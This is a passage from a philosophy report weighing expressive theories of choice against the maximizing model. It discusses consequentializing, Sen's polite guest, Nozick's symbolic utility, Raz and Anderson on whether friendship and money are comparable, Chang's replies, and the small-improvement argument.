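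Blackburn also warns that almost any act is consistent with many different principles. Kant's shopkeeper gives a child the right change, as an honest man would, but does so out of self-interest. The difficulty is worse with groups. In an example Blackburn takes from Philip Pettit, three editors will publish a paper only if it is original, important and scholarly. Each thinks it fails on one count, but each picks a different one, so all three vote to reject it. The author may decide that the journal considers his topic unimportant, when two of the three editors think it important. Majorities also think the paper original and scholarly. Blackburn concludes that in contested cases an act has no single public meaning, only the interpretations that different groups put on it.

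He proposes a stricter test, Credibility, under which a group counts as committed to a principle only if there is no credible way to make sense of what it openly affirms without that principle. Suppose a club bars everyone who lives south of a river, and the only salient difference is that the people to the south are black and those to the north are white. If no innocent explanation is believable, the club is committed to racial exclusion even if nobody ever mentioned race. The editors, by contrast, are not committed to any view about the author's topic.

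This sensibly guards against reading contempt into everything, but it would not support all of Anderson and Pildes's verdicts. A man who complimented a colleague on her dress in 1960 might credibly have meant only to be polite. Blackburn could still criticize him, without appealing to a hidden principle, for failing to consider how the remark treated her as a colleague.

Blackburn also doubts that anyone needs the idea of expressive harm. A speed limit exists to prevent injuries, but a court can convict a speeding driver without showing that he endangered anyone at the time. Similarly, a rule requiring people to consider their neighbours may exist to prevent ordinary harms such as lost sleep and humiliation, and the teenagers break it even if nobody wakes up. Strudler objects that someone who justifies rules by their results must be prepared to accept a rule that demeans innocent people if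 that rule had the best results. He adds that merely taking this possibility seriously expresses contempt for them.

The first part of Strudler's objection counts against anyone who justifies all rules by their consequences. The second part assumes that weighing people's standing against other goods is itself an insult, which a consequentialist would dispute. But Blackburn leaves open whether the rules rest on consequences or on something like Kantian respect. His argument gives Anderson and Pildes a good reason to stop treating insult as a separate kind of damage, but no reason to abandon R, since he too relies on norms about what people must consider and which reasons they must reject.

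## Whether expressive choice can be rewritten as maximizing

The maximizing model places no limit on what an agent may care about. Its defenders can therefore accept everything Anderson and Pildes say about the callous son and deny that it counts against the model. If it matters that a man should not avoid his mother for his own comfort, they can include that fact in the description of what happens when he avoids her.

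### Writing the reason into the outcome

Suppose the son is healthy but finds hospitals depressing. A visit would cause him 5 units of unpleasantness and give his mother 3 units of pleasure, so it scores −2, while staying at home scores 0. The maximizer redescribes "not visiting" as "not visiting out of callousness" and subtracts 10. Staying at home then scores −10, so the son maximizes by going. If he were contagious, "not visiting in order to protect her" would carry no penalty.

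A fixed penalty does not quite reproduce the norm against treating his comfort as a reason. If the visit caused him 15 units of discomfort, it would score −12, and he would maximize by staying at home. The maximizer can avoid this by ranking every visit above every callous absence, however unpleasant the visit. A ranking need not come from adding up advantages and disadvantages, so a norm that excludes a consideration outright does not defeat the maximizer's reply.

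In 1993 the philosopher James Dreier gave a general recipe for consequentializing a moral theory, which is to build whatever features of an action the theory treats as relevant into the action's consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a mechanical version, which ranks the outcome of every act the theory permits above the outcome of every alternative it forbids. An "outcome" here is everything that would be the case if the agent acted, including the act itself and the motive for it. Dreier argues that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts in every possible case.

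### The guest and the cake

Redescription works best in cases like Amartya Sen's example of a polite guest. Her host offers her a plate with a small slice of cake and a medium one. She would enjoy the medium slice more, but she thinks it rude to take the largest slice, so she takes the small one. If the plate also held a large slice, she would take the medium one.

A guest offered three slices chooses the medium one, but when the host removes the large slice, she switches to the small one. Her choices violate contraction consistency, the condition that an option chosen from a larger set should also be chosen from any smaller set that still contains it. No ranking of the slices by size can produce both choices, because she would have to rank medium above small when there are three slices and small above medium when there are two.

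Suppose the slices are worth 1, 2 and 3 to her, and taking the largest on the plate costs her 1.5 in embarrassment.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate with two slices | 1 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | |
| Plate with three slices | 1 | 2 | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 |

She now picks the option with the highest number each time. She also no longer violates contraction consistency, because "the medium slice, which is the largest" and "the medium slice, with a larger one beside it" are different options, and no plate offers both.

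This redescription is a good one because anyone can see which slice is the largest before knowing what the guest will do, and because a further prediction follows from the numbers. If the large slice were worth 5 to her, taking it would score 3.5, so she should take it even though that is rude. If she still refused, a defender of the maximizing model would have to stop treating embarrassment as a fixed deduction.

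Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, pointed out that preferences may depend on the process of choosing, including who does the choosing. The guest might happily eat the medium slice if her host put it on her plate. He thought a suitably general version of maximizing could accommodate such cases, but that economists would have to give up some of the regularities they usually expect in people's choices.

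### When two outcomes may count as different

The same method works for a guest whose choices reflect neither manners nor any other reason. Suppose he takes the small slice on Mondays, the medium one on Tuesdays and whichever is nearest the window on Wednesdays. If each outcome includes the day and the full list of alternatives, a theorist can assign utility 1 to whatever he takes and 0 to everything else. Anyone's choices can be described as maximizing in this way, so the axioms no longer rule out any pattern of choice.

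The best answer to this problem is Broome's restriction, which allows theorists to distinguish two outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Broome illustrates it with Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to climbing mountains, because climbing frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers climbing to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains. His preferences seem to go in a circle, but they don't if staying at home after turning down Rome counts as a different outcome from staying at home after turning down the mountains.

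On Broome's view, Maurice may treat the two ways of staying at home as different outcomes only if the difference between them justifies a preference. It does if staying at home out of cowardice is bad in some way. If his worry is groundless, the two count as one outcome and he is irrational. Sen's guest passes the same test because courtesy is worth caring about, but a guest who took the smaller slice only when the number of slices was even would fail it.

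Applying Broome's rule requires a view about which differences are worth caring about, and Anderson's theory of fitting attitudes is one such view. A maximizer who accepts the rule has to decide whether it is rational to care about expressing respect before she can tell whether someone has violated the axioms, so she can't use the axioms to decide it.

Redescription also requires preferences that no choice could reveal. The table gives the medium slice 0.5 when it is the largest and 2 when it is not, but no host can offer a choice between those two outcomes, because the same plate can't both hold a larger slice and not hold one. Maurice can't choose between his two ways of staying at home either. This isn't a problem if preferences are judgments, but an economist who defines preference as what someone chooses can't use these descriptions to complete the ranking.

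In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) counts a moral theory as consequentialist only if a single complete ranking of possible worlds, the same for every agent and in every situation, places exactly the right options at the top of every finite set of alternatives. He proves that a theory meets this definition if and only if it satisfies three conditions.

- Agent neutrality: the options that are right for one agent to choose from a set are right for any other agent choosing from the same set.
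- No moral dilemmas: every set of alternatives contains at least one right option.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in a set that contains both, then y is never right when x is available.

Several familiar views violate dominance. Consider a lenient utilitarian who permits any option that produces at least 80 per cent of the well-being the best one would. If the available worlds contain 120, 100 and 80 units, she permits 120 and 100 but forbids 80, which falls short of 96. If they contain 100, 80 and 60 units, she permits 80. She violates dominance because she forbids the 80-unit world in the first case and permits it in the second, although the 100-unit world is available and permitted in both. The polite guest also violates dominance if her rule describes slices only by size.

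Some consequentializers respond by letting the value of an outcome depend on the agent or on the other alternatives. Brown objects that too many rankings would then fit the theory equally well. If no one ever chooses between an outcome in one set of alternatives and an outcome in another, a theorist can reverse their order without changing any verdict, so no single ranking can be identified as "the good". This is a serious problem for someone who thinks there is one thing everyone ought to maximize, but less so for a decision theorist who uses utility only to represent preferences.

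### Nozick's symbolic utility

In his 1991 lectures, *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, Nozick offers a more detailed way to score what actions mean. A dieter who adopts the rule "never eat snacks between meals" makes each snack stand for all the others, so when one tempts her, she sees in it the poor health that a lifetime of snacking would bring. Standard decision theory credits an action with the utility of what it causes, and Nozick thinks an action can also get utility from what it symbolizes.

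One sign of this is that people persist with an action after learning it doesn't have the effects they wanted. Nozick suggests that some people support certain drug laws because the laws symbolize reducing drug use, whether or not they reduce it. He does not think all such behaviour is foolish. Being ethical can symbolize being a rational or caring person, and he counts this symbolism among people's reasons for being ethical.

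In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Nozick proposed that a rational agent maximizes "decision-value", a weighted sum of three quantities:

DV(A) = w₁ × CEU(A) + w₂ × EEU(A) + w₃ × SU(A)

CEU is causal expected utility, which weights each outcome by the act's tendency to bring it about. EEU is evidential expected utility, which weights each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the act. The two differ when an act indicates something it does not cause. Suppose a gene inclines people to a certain career and also gives them a disease. Choosing the career is then evidence of having the disease, which lowers EEU, but the choice does not cause the disease, so CEU is unchanged. SU is the utility of what the act symbolizes.

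The son's visit had a causal score of −2. Suppose its evidential score is also −2, its symbolic utility is 6, each weight is one third, and staying at home scores 0 on all three measures. The decision-value of the visit is (−2 − 2 + 6)/3, or about 0.67, so he goes. If the visit becomes 10 units more unpleasant, its decision-value falls to (−12 − 12 + 6)/3 = −6, and he stays at home. Under Nozick's sum, then, enough discomfort can outweigh loyalty, whereas the norm requires the son not to weigh his comfort at all.

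Nozick also considers whether an action gains utility directly from what it symbolizes, or whether it only lets someone express an attitude, and expressing the attitude has utility. His example is compulsive hand-washing. If washing always symbolizes freedom from guilt, and freedom from guilt is always worth a great deal, it is puzzling that people ever stop. But if the benefit comes from expressing an attitude, it can shrink when someone has expressed that attitude recently.

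This makes sense for hand-washing but not for love. A son who visited yesterday may have less reason to come today because his mother is tired or his children need him, but hardly because he has recently expressed enough devotion. Anderson and Pildes cite Nozick as an ally because he too wants decision theory to include what actions express. But they deny that expression is usually the goal, and their view fits the son better, since he should visit for his mother's sake.

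Nozick himself denies that symbolic utility fits the usual expected utility formula. A 50% chance of reaching a goal need not have half the symbolic utility of reaching it. It may have none, or more than half. For example, a son who sets out through a snowstorm with a 50% chance of getting to the hospital surely shows no less devotion than one who walks across the street. Nozick also suggests that certainty has symbolic value, which might explain why people prefer a sure $2,400 in Allais's puzzle.

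A maximizer can include the risk in the description of each prize, so that "reaching her after risking failure" differs from "reaching her with no risk of failure". But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes that the agent has preferences over every lottery that mixes the available prizes, and a lottery with an even chance of failure cannot have "reaching her with no risk of failure" as a prize. The new descriptions therefore avoid the counterexample but make some of the lotteries the theorem requires incoherent. The maximizer may still be able to rank the son's options, but will find it much harder to assign them meaningful numbers.

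### One broken promise to prevent two

Some moral rules, like the truthful doctor's, forbid a wrong even when committing it would prevent more wrongs of the same kind. Suppose Abe follows such a rule about promises, and can stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs only by breaking his own. If a broken promise is simply a bad outcome, two are worse than one, so Abe should break his.

Consequentializers usually reply that outcomes rank differently for different agents. Abe should rank breaking his own promise as worse than two other people breaking theirs, while Bert and Carl should each be most concerned about their own. Douglas Portmore defends this by arguing that people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do. This claim is independently plausible, and many critics of consequentialism accept it, so the new ranking is not just devised to get the desired verdict.

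But suppose Abe can avoid breaking two promises next month only by breaking one today. All three breaches would be his own, so if he ranks his options by how few promises he himself breaks, breaking today's promise ranks highest. An absolute prohibition would still forbid it.

Assigning infinite disvalue to forbidden acts is not enough to rewrite an absolute ban as maximizing. Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, describes how a consequentializer could restate an absolute ban on lying by giving each agent's own lies infinite disvalue. But two infinite losses are no greater than one, so an agent who must lie either once today or twice next month would face a tie, and the ranking would permit today's lie. To forbid that lie, the consequentializer must make value relative to times as well as agents, so that at any given time an agent ranks their own lies at that time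 lowest.

That gives the right verdict, but special responsibility no longer explains it, because Abe will be just as responsible for his promises next month as he is for today's. The rule's defenders have a simpler explanation. The person to whom Abe made today's promise has a claim on him, and his expected weakness next month does not release him from it. I am less confident about the verdict for trivial promises than for killing, since people may sensibly break trivial promises to avoid worse lapses. But the consequentializer can also allow for this, and still has to explain the cases in which the rule holds.

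### Matching the verdicts and explaining them

Dreier thinks that two theories with the same verdicts in every possible case are the same theory in different notation, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. If he is right, Anderson and the maximizer have no real disagreement.

But translation works in both directions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can turn utilitarianism into a Kantian theory by saying that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximizes pleasure, though this would not make Bentham a Kantian. Theories that reach the same verdicts can also give different grounds for them. Two people may both think cruelty is wrong, one because God forbids it and the other because it hurts. If they became convinced that God commands cruelty, only the first would have to change her mind.

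Brown avoids this issue by defining consequentialism as the claim that right acts and acts with the best outcomes are the same acts, without saying that either explains the other. He cites Anderson among those who object that consequentialism gets the order of explanation backwards, but sets the objection aside. His definition suits his proof but doesn't answer Anderson's main complaint.

Portmore's explanation is that reasons for acting come from reasons for preferring some outcomes to others, since anyone who acts intentionally is trying to make the world go a certain way. He therefore has to start with independent judgments about what people should prefer, and revise these and his moral judgments until they fit together. He can't copy his ranking of outcomes from another theory's verdicts, because a copied ranking would always match the verdicts but couldn't explain them. A ranking with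 independent support might explain them, but it may not match. For example, a father might be morally required to turn his daughter in to the police and yet reasonably prefer the outcome in which he doesn't.

Christopher Howard objects that even Portmore's kind of explanation misidentifies the reason for acting. Suppose the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. Your reason to refuse seems to be the value of the person you would kill, not a preference for keeping your own hands clean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry replies that the preference may itself come from the victim's value. Because you owe her respect, you should prefer not to kill her, and so you should not kill her. This answers the charge of self-indulgence, but it also makes respect the source of the preference, much as Anderson believes. She can fairly ask why respect must determine a ranking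 of outcomes before it can give anyone a reason.

Hurley argues in *Against The Tyranny of Outcomes* that theories centred on outcomes replace the search for good reasons with a search for the reasons it would be best to have. An example is a contagious son who stays away from his mother in hospital only because hospitals depress him. If motives count in ranking outcomes, it would be better for him to stay away out of concern for her. But if he tries to feel concern because that outcome ranks higher, he is concerned about the ranking, whereas the better motive requires him to care whether she catches his illness.

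A defender of the maximizing model can reply that people need not think about utility to maximize it, and that the numbers only describe the pattern of a good son's choices. This is fair, and such descriptions can be useful. The philosopher Seth Lazar restates his own non-consequentialist theory in consequentialist form so that he can use decision theory to work out what it requires when people are unsure of the facts. But a description of the son's choices does not compete with Anderson and Pildes's account of his reasons. An outcome described as "he stayed away to spare himself distress" should get a low score if he merely dislikes hospitals and no penalty if his mother used to beat him. Whoever assigns the scores has to judge when a son's distress is a good reason for staying away, and the utility function can only record that judgment.

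## Friendship and money: arguments that some goods cannot be compared

A maximizer has to rank her options, however richly she describes them. Raz and Anderson each argue that nobody can rank certain pairs of goods, such as friendship and money, because of what those goods are. Philosophers call this claim constitutive incommensurability, though in this report's terms the goods would be incomparable.

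Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, tests both arguments on a case in which an eccentric billionaire offers her a million dollars to end her close friendship with Eve. The money matters only for what it would buy. If Chang needed it for an operation to save her mother's life, she would be choosing between the friendship and her mother's life. The arguments therefore concern money that would be spent on things like a new car, a luxury cruise or a fine meal.

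### Raz's argument from indignation

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz considers an offer of a large sum of money to leave one's spouse for a month. Most people would refuse and would resent the suggestion that they might accept. Psychologists have measured reactions to such exchanges, but Raz's argument depends on the belief behind the reactions. Chang reconstructs the argument as follows.

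1. Refusing to sell a friendship, and feeling indignant at the suggestion, is part of being a friend. Social conventions make this so.
2. These responses symbolize a high regard for friendship.
3. They can symbolize this only because of a belief about how friendship compares with money.
4. The belief cannot be that friendship is worse than money or equally good, since neither belief would explain a special regard for friendship.
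5. Nor can it be that friendship is better, because people who believed that would be willing to buy friends, and they are not.
6. The belief must therefore be that friendship and money are incomparable, and only people who hold it can have friends.
7. So for anyone who has friends, friendship and money are incomparable.

Raz acknowledges that people often give up friendships for money indirectly, for example by taking a better-paid job far away, and that nobody is indignant about it. He explains that companionship, though not for sale, is one part of a life that also includes work, and people may decide for themselves how to balance the two. But taking cash to drop a friend has a different symbolic meaning.

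Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *The Meaning of Money* (2015) argues that the meaning of money and market exchange is a contingent social construct. Raz can accept this, because he already thinks that conventions determine what friendship is. He would have to add that in a society where friends happily took such payments, they would have some other kind of relationship.

Raz's conclusion holds only for people who take part in friendship. According to him, someone who says that money is more important to him than friends makes no mistake, but is incapable of having friends. Chang objects that friendship and money could then be incomparable for one person and comparable for another, with no further fact about who is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open how serious this objection is. The objection matters less in the dispute over the maximizing model, because the model requires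 each agent's own preferences to be complete, and incomplete preferences among people who have friends would be enough to damage it.

But a friend who turns down every sum seems to have complete preferences between the friendship and the money, even if Raz is right that their values can't be compared. She prefers keeping Eve to a million dollars, and to ten million. Raz thinks that reason permits either choice when two options are incomparable, yet he also thinks that a friend must refuse the money.

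### Whether friends must believe it

Chang finds it hard to see how judging that a friendship is worth more than a dollar could disqualify anyone from being a friend. A true friend of Eve's would surely think her more valuable than the two packs of bubble gum a dollar buys. Chang also imagines someone who has never considered whether friendship and money are comparable. If a philosopher asks him, his answer can hardly reveal that all his past friendships were something else, though his answer to whether he would trade a friend for a dollar might well do so.

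Raz could reply that the belief need not be a philosophical opinion, since he likens it to an attitude such as respect, and a person can respect her friends without a theory of respect. This makes the requirement more plausible. But someone who respects Eve in this way can still judge Eve to be worth more than a dollar, so the attitude is not a belief in incomparability.

Believing that friendship is incomparable with money would also be a strange way to show high regard for friendship, because money would then be just as incomparable with friendship. Someone who thinks chocolate mousse incomparable with cheese and crackers is not honouring the mousse. Chang suspects that Raz's argument draws on a looser sense of "incomparable", in which a critic applies the word to Maurizio Pollini's performance of Chopin because it is so much better than the others. Calling a friendship incomparable with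 money in this sense does express high regard, but it also ranks the friendship above the money.

Raz points out a gap in the argument that friendship is not better than money. A person might rank avoiding a direct exchange first, having the friendship second and having the money third. She would then refuse both to sell a friend and to buy one, even though she thinks friendship better than money. Raz replies that this ranking fits people's choices but not how they value the two goods. If they thought friendship better, they would have to condemn anyone who gives it up for money as acting against reason. Most people instead regard such a person's life as poorer in some ways and richer in others.

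Chang answers that choosing money over friendship is sometimes plainly a mistake. Someone who has the necessities of life but no friends or luxuries, and an equal chance of acquiring either, should pursue friends. Someone with a loving family, many friends and few comforts might reasonably pursue luxuries. Chang is right that the better choice depends on what else a person has. This also weakens Raz's claim about condemnation, because people can think friendship the better good and still hesitate to criticize a stranger whose circumstances they don't know.

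People may be reluctant to buy friends simply because nobody sells them. Money can buy the conditions for a friendship, such as free time to spend with someone, but not the care and shared history that make it a friendship. Chang imagines offering God her yacht in exchange for altering the past so that she and another person have long been friends. A lonely yacht owner should accept that trade. In her doctoral thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), she compares this with a childless woman who spends her life savings on adopting a baby. Paying doesn't prevent the woman from loving the child as other parents love theirs.

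Raz also overlooks beliefs that do not compare friendship with money at all. An expressive norm of the kind Anderson and Pildes describe could say that money is not a reason for ending a friendship. A friend who accepts this norm will refuse the billionaire, and her refusal will show regard for Eve, whether or not she has any view about which good is better. This undermines the assumption that the symbolism requires a comparative belief, and so the argument fails even if friends never judge friendship "better". (It would also fail if the two goods could be on a par, the fourth relation that Chang defends elsewhere.)

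Friendship might require people to believe that it is incomparable with money, but that belief could still be false. Chang argues this by adapting a point from the philosopher G. E. Moore. Nobody can coherently think "I believe that it is raining, and my belief is false", but a person's belief that it is raining may be false. Only the starting point of Raz's argument survives, which is that refusing to sell friends expresses regard for them and may be part of what friendship is.

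### Anderson's "no good reasons" principle

The distinction between what people must believe and what is true would be less useful against Anderson, because on her theory a thing is good if it is rational to value it, and there is no further question of whether valuing it is accurate. "Practical Reason and Incommensurable Goods" (1997) extends this view to comparisons.

1. A judgment about value has a truth value only if it serves a practical function, such as guiding attitudes or actions.
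2. If there is no good reason to compare the overall values of two goods, a judgment that ranks them serves no practical function.
3. Such a judgment is therefore neither true nor false.
4. So the two goods are incomparable.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests calling this "constitutive indeterminacy", because Anderson does not say it is false that one good is better. The difference is small under the definition in Chang's *Introduction* to the volume containing Anderson's essay, where two items are incomparable if there is no true claim that a positive value relation holds between them, whether such claims are false or lack a truth value.

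Anderson names three ways in which comparing can lack a point.

- It may be boring or silly, like compiling a guide to the ten billion greatest artworks of all time.
- It may be better to leave a choice to whims and moods, as when someone decides how to spend a leisurely Sunday.
- The goods may play such different roles in deliberation that comparing them head to head is incoherent. Anderson's example is having to give up a friendship to save one's dying mother.

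Chang answers the charge of silliness by describing choices that would give such comparisons a point. The judge of a youth art contest may have to choose between a piece of doggerel and some subway graffiti. A charity may have to choose between funding a Bach concerto and a temporary display of a Picasso nude. Artistic merit would be relevant in both cases, though not the only consideration. If every comparison would have a point in some possible choice, Anderson's principle never shows that any two goods are incomparable.

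Her reply works because someone may need to know how any two entries in the guide compare, even though nobody should compile the guide itself. Anderson could still point out that a judge's need for a verdict does not guarantee that there is a correct one. The judge may have to award a prize even if neither work is better and the two are not equal. So the examples show that pointlessness is no evidence of incomparability here, but not that the works are comparable.

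The principle also conflicts with transitivity. Suppose one judge has reason to compare the artistic merit of paintings A and B, and another has reason to compare B and C, but nobody will ever have reason to compare A and C. If A is better than B and B is better than C, transitivity implies that A is better than C, but Anderson's principle implies that this claim has no truth value. She could avoid the conflict by counting the derivation itself as a practical function, or by counting merely possible choices, but with either change the principle would rule out very little.

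Her appeal to whims is even weaker. Someone may properly choose between chocolate cake and passion fruit mousse on a whim, but Chang observes that they could still have good reason to compare how nutritious the two are. Being free to choose without a reason doesn't mean there is no reason to compare. Even if it did, the argument would apply only to choices that don't need reasons, and philosophers mainly worry about incomparability in choices that do.

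### A dying mother and a friendship

The third way is the most serious because it draws on Anderson's account of how people should value one another. She thinks someone who must lose a friend to save her mother should consider what she owes each of them, and need not put both on a common scale. Anderson distinguishes goods with weight, which people properly add up and trade off, from goods with status, which call for a certain kind of treatment. She argues that anyone who treated mothers and friends as differing only in weight would have to maximize the number or endurance of such valuable people, or feel different degrees of the same attitude toward them. But a daughter's love for her mother differs in kind from her affection for a friend.

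Chang replies that Anderson has packed four further claims into the idea of comparison.

- *Comparable goods share a unit of measurement.* But a friendship that is at least as good as another in every respect, and better in one, is the better friendship, though nobody can measure either in units.
- *The better item contains a larger quantity of some value.* But a Monet can be better than a child's finger painting because of the quality of its beauty.
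- *Rational agents must maximize the value they compare.* But someone can compare options in order to find one that is good enough.
- *Comparing commits people to producing the best state of affairs.* But one option can be better than another as a way of fulfilling a duty.

Without these claims, the difference between weight and status does not make comparison incoherent. This answer succeeds because Anderson's objections apply to measuring friends and mothers in common units or to maximizing their number, and a person can rank the options without doing either.

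Chang and Anderson still disagree about the choice between a friendship and a mother's life. Chang thinks a person should normally give up the friendship because her mother's life is more valuable. Anderson objects that this description leaves out what the person owes to each, which the right choice depends on. Chang agrees that such details can matter, but insists that, other things being on a par, saving the mother has greater merit. Anderson could accept that verdict and say that the obligations explain the ranking, so that comparing the options is the result of deliberation and not its method. This is a plausible view of how people should think about their mothers and friends, but by adopting it Anderson would concede that the options are comparable.

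Anderson is also right that one good often can't make up for the loss of another. Chang discusses someone offered a thrilling job in a city far from her friends. If exciting work can't replace intimate friendships, she loses something whichever she chooses, and can reasonably regret the loss even if she chooses correctly. One option may still be better even if neither good can replace the other.

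### Emphatic comparability

If friendship is better than money, it seems to be better in a special way. Raz speaks of high regard for friendship, and Anderson says that some goods have an "incomparably higher value altogether". But Anderson's phrase already implies that the goods are comparable on the definition used here, because "higher" is a positive description of how they relate.

A natural way to explain "higher" is lexical superiority, which means that any friendship is better than any amount of money. Chang rejects this because some friendships have little value. She imagines a distant friendship with the local butcher, in which they exchange forced pleasantries about politics and each other's children. She would rather have this friendship than not, but it is not better than a million dollars' worth of luxuries.

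She proposes instead that one particular good, A, is emphatically better than another, B, if it meets two conditions.

1. A is better than B.
2. A is better than any good of B's type that is at least as good as B.

Friendship with Eve is emphatically better than a million dollars if it is better than that sum and any larger one. Friendship with the butcher does not meet this standard. Chang counts one type of good as higher than another if at least one example of the first is emphatically better than an example of the second. Friendship can therefore be a higher type of good than money, even though some friendships are worth less than some sums of money.

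A friendship can be better than any amount of money even if both are measured on a single scale. Suppose that luxuries costing *m* million dollars add 10*m*/(*m* + 1) units to someone's well-being. One million dollars adds 5 units, four million add 8 and nine million add 9, but no sum adds as much as 10. If the butcher's friendship adds 2 units and Eve's adds 12, a million dollars is better than the butcher's friendship, but Eve's is better than any amount of money.

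On the same numbers, a 1% chance of losing Eve would lower the person's expected well-being by 0.12 units. If she maximizes expected well-being, about $12,000 would compensate her. Under lexical superiority, no amount of money could compensate for any chance of losing a friend, so she would violate the continuity axiom, as the truthful doctor does. Emphatic betterness avoids this violation and is compatible with the maximizing model.

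It explains less well why people take offence. Chang thinks that believing friendship is significantly better than money could justify indignation as well as refusal. But a homeowner offered a dollar for the house is more likely to laugh than to take offence, and a higher bid would make the offer less ridiculous. Raising the billionaire's offer to ten million dollars would not make it less insulting to Eve. The offer offends because it suggests that money could be a reason to drop her, and an expressive norm explains this better than any difference in value does.

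### Refusing to weigh an offer

Chang doubts that friendship forbids even comparing the options. She imagines being offered a million dollars to chop down weeds in the Australian outback, a job she knows would end her close friendship with Eve. The job has little to recommend it except the pay. Most people think she may weigh this offer, though taking it might still wrong Eve. Chang then looks for a difference between this offer and the billionaire's that would forbid her to weigh the billionaire's. She finds none in Eve's feelings or in what the comparison would reveal about her own character.

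The outback employer pays her to chop weeds, and she would be glad if the friendship survived, whereas the billionaire pays her specifically to end it. A norm against treating money as a reason for ending a friendship therefore applies directly to the billionaire's offer, but not to the job. This norm does not make the goods incomparable, since a person can have many reasons for refusing to weigh two options, including having promised not to.

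The thesis *What Money Can't Buy* revises Raz's argument. It rejects his claim that friendship and money are incomparable, but holds that a friend must recognize that comparing options serves a more general purpose than gaining money. Judged by that purpose, the friend may do better to give up the more profitable option, however large the sum.

Chang also objects on moral grounds to building a ban on comparison into friendship, because the ban would turn friendship into a "black box" whose occupants could not see reasons to leave. She argues that even devotion to God cannot require people to turn away from reasons to question it. This is a strong objection to a ban on all reflection, but the norm about money is much narrower. Someone can refuse to count the billionaire's million as a reason for dropping Eve and still reconsider the friendship if Eve turns out to be cruel.

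## The small-improvement argument and its rival explanations

Raz has another argument that some options do not rank, and it does not depend on what friendship requires. In his example, the options are a career as a lawyer and a career as a clarinettist. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary doesn't seem to settle which career is better.

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this the small-improvement argument. Applied to the two careers, it runs as follows.

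1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical career.
2. The legal career with the raise is better than the legal career without it.
3. The legal career with the raise is not better than the musical career.
4. So the original legal career is not better than the musical career, not worse and not equally good.

The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other, just as lengthening one of two sticks of equal length makes it longer than the other.

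An older version of the argument relies only on a fact about a person's preferences, whereas Raz's relies on a fact about the careers themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at the older version in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce presented it in 1958, crediting Howard Raiffa. Ronald de Sousa used it in 1974 against the completeness axiom. If someone prefers neither career, and still prefers neither after the raise, her preferences are incomplete. She can't have been indifferent between the careers, because transitivity would then require her to prefer the better-paid legal career to the musical one.

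### Ignorance

Perhaps one career is better, or the two are exactly equal, and the chooser cannot tell which. The first premise is false if one career is better, and the third is false if they are equal, since the raise would then make law better. Comparing such different lives is hard, so it is fair to ask how anyone can be sure of either premise.

Chang answers with a case in which it is hard to see what the chooser could be missing. A woman finds that a sharp, pungent cup of coffee tastes neither better nor worse to her than a soothing cup of jasmine tea. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better to her than the original tea, but not better than the coffee. She has tasted both drinks, and the question is only which tastes better to her. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested that her memory of the coffee may fade before she gets to the tea, as happened to him with whiskies.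 Chang replies that the example could instead involve a blue dress and a red dress, both in plain view.

These examples suit the preference version well but give less support to the career example, because people have more authority about which dress they like than about which life would be better for them. Chang therefore imagines a philosophy department comparing the talent that two candidates, Aye and Bea, have shown in their writings. The committee studies everything, consults widely and concludes that neither has shown more talent. Its members believe they have evidence for this conclusion, not just a lack of evidence that one candidate is ahead. Chang argues that anyone who thinks they are mistaken must explain why careful people make this mistake so regularly.

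A defender of the ignorance view could say that the committee has discovered only that the candidates are close. But if they were very close, one more good article by Aye should put her ahead, yet the committee might well hesitate as much as before. The defender then has to say that the committee's members are unsure across a wide range even though they feel confident in their verdict, which is possible but makes the view less attractive.

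Chang also gives a version of the argument that does not rely on judgments about particular cases. Suppose the legal career is better than the musical one at some high salary and worse at some low salary, and that a single dollar can never turn a worse career into a better one. Then, as the salary rises a dollar at a time, it must reach some level, S, at which the legal career is neither better nor worse. If the two careers were equally good at S, the legal career would be better at S plus 50 cents and worse at S minus 50 cents. Those salaries are a dollar apart, which contradicts the supposition about a single dollar. So the careers are not equally good at S.

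The reasoning is valid, but anyone who ranks all careers on one scale will reject the premise that a dollar can never make the difference. For them, if dollars are added one at a time, some dollar must move the legal career above the musical one, just as adding sand grain by grain eventually tips an accurate balance. This version is therefore unlikely to persuade someone who was unmoved by the original example.

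If the chooser is merely ignorant, there is a right answer, and she should look for more evidence. When she can find no more, she might compare the expected values of the two careers. But if she had an exact estimate for each, the estimates would rarely tie, and a raise would break any tie. Someone who has no preference before or after the raise therefore lacks exact estimates. Her ignorance can leave her without a complete ranking to act on, even if one career really is better.

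### Vagueness

Broome thinks the problem arises because "better than" is vague. For some men, it is neither true nor false that they are bald, even if someone has counted their hairs. Likewise, it may be neither true nor false that the legal career is better. There may be several acceptable ways of weighing income against fulfilment, with law ahead on some and music ahead on others. The raise puts law ahead on a few more, but not on all.

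On this view, the first and third premises are not true. They seem true because people easily confuse "not clearly better" with "clearly not better". Since every acceptable weighing ranks the careers, either one is better or they are equal, though it is indeterminate which.

Broome also argues that the vagueness of "better than" leaves no room for incommensurability. Suppose law and music were incommensurable across a band of legal salaries. If the top of this band were blurred, then at some salary music would clearly not be better than law, but it would be indeterminate whether law was better than music. Broome's collapsing principle rules this out. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) formulate it in *The case for comparability* as the claim that if y is not better than x, and it is not determinately false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. Law would therefore be better at that salary,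 which contradicts the assumption that this was indeterminate. So the band could exist only if its edges were perfectly sharp, and it is hard to believe that a word like "better" has such sharp boundaries.

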